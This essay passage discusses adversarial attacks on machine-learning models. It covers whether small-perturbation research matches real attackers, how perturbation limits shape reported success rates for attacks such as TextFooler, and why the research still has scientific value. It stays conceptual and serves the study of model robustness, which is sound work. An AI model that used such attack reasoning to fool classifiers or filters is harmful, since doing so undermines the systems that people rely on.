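Sceptics argue that researchers study small perturbations mainly because they are easy to measure. A real attacker can usually send any input that works. A fraudster can submit a different photograph, a spammer can rewrite a message, and someone who wants to avoid face recognition can cover their face. These methods often take less effort than making thousands of queries, and the attacker does not have to keep the input close to an original.

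Reported success rates also depend heavily on the limits researchers set on an attack's changes. The attacks that Zarzecki and Arabas tested went from rarely to usually succeeding as the pixel limit grew, and TextFooler's success rate fell sharply when Morris and colleagues required replacement words to preserve meaning and grammar. A reported rate is therefore weak evidence about a deployed system unless the limit matches the changes an attacker could make undetected in that system.

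A model that fails under a tight perturbation limit also fails under looser ones. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so if robust accuracy is at most 5% at the first limit, it is at most 5% at the second. The same is true when the attacker has no limit. But a model that resists small perturbations may still be easy to fool with larger ones.

Small perturbations are also worth studying for scientific reasons, because they show that a model can reach the right answer in ways that people don't, which ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal. RobustBench adds that work on them has helped with transfer learning and interpreting models. Bartoldson and colleagues worry that if researchers can't make models robust on CIFAR-10, doing so for much larger models may be impractical.

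In security, how much the size of a change matters depends largely on what the attacker needs to preserve. It matters a great deal to a caller who uses AudioShield and wants the other person to understand every word, or to someone who uploads a pirated film past a copyright filter and wants it to remain watchable. It matters much less to a thief who can wear a mask.
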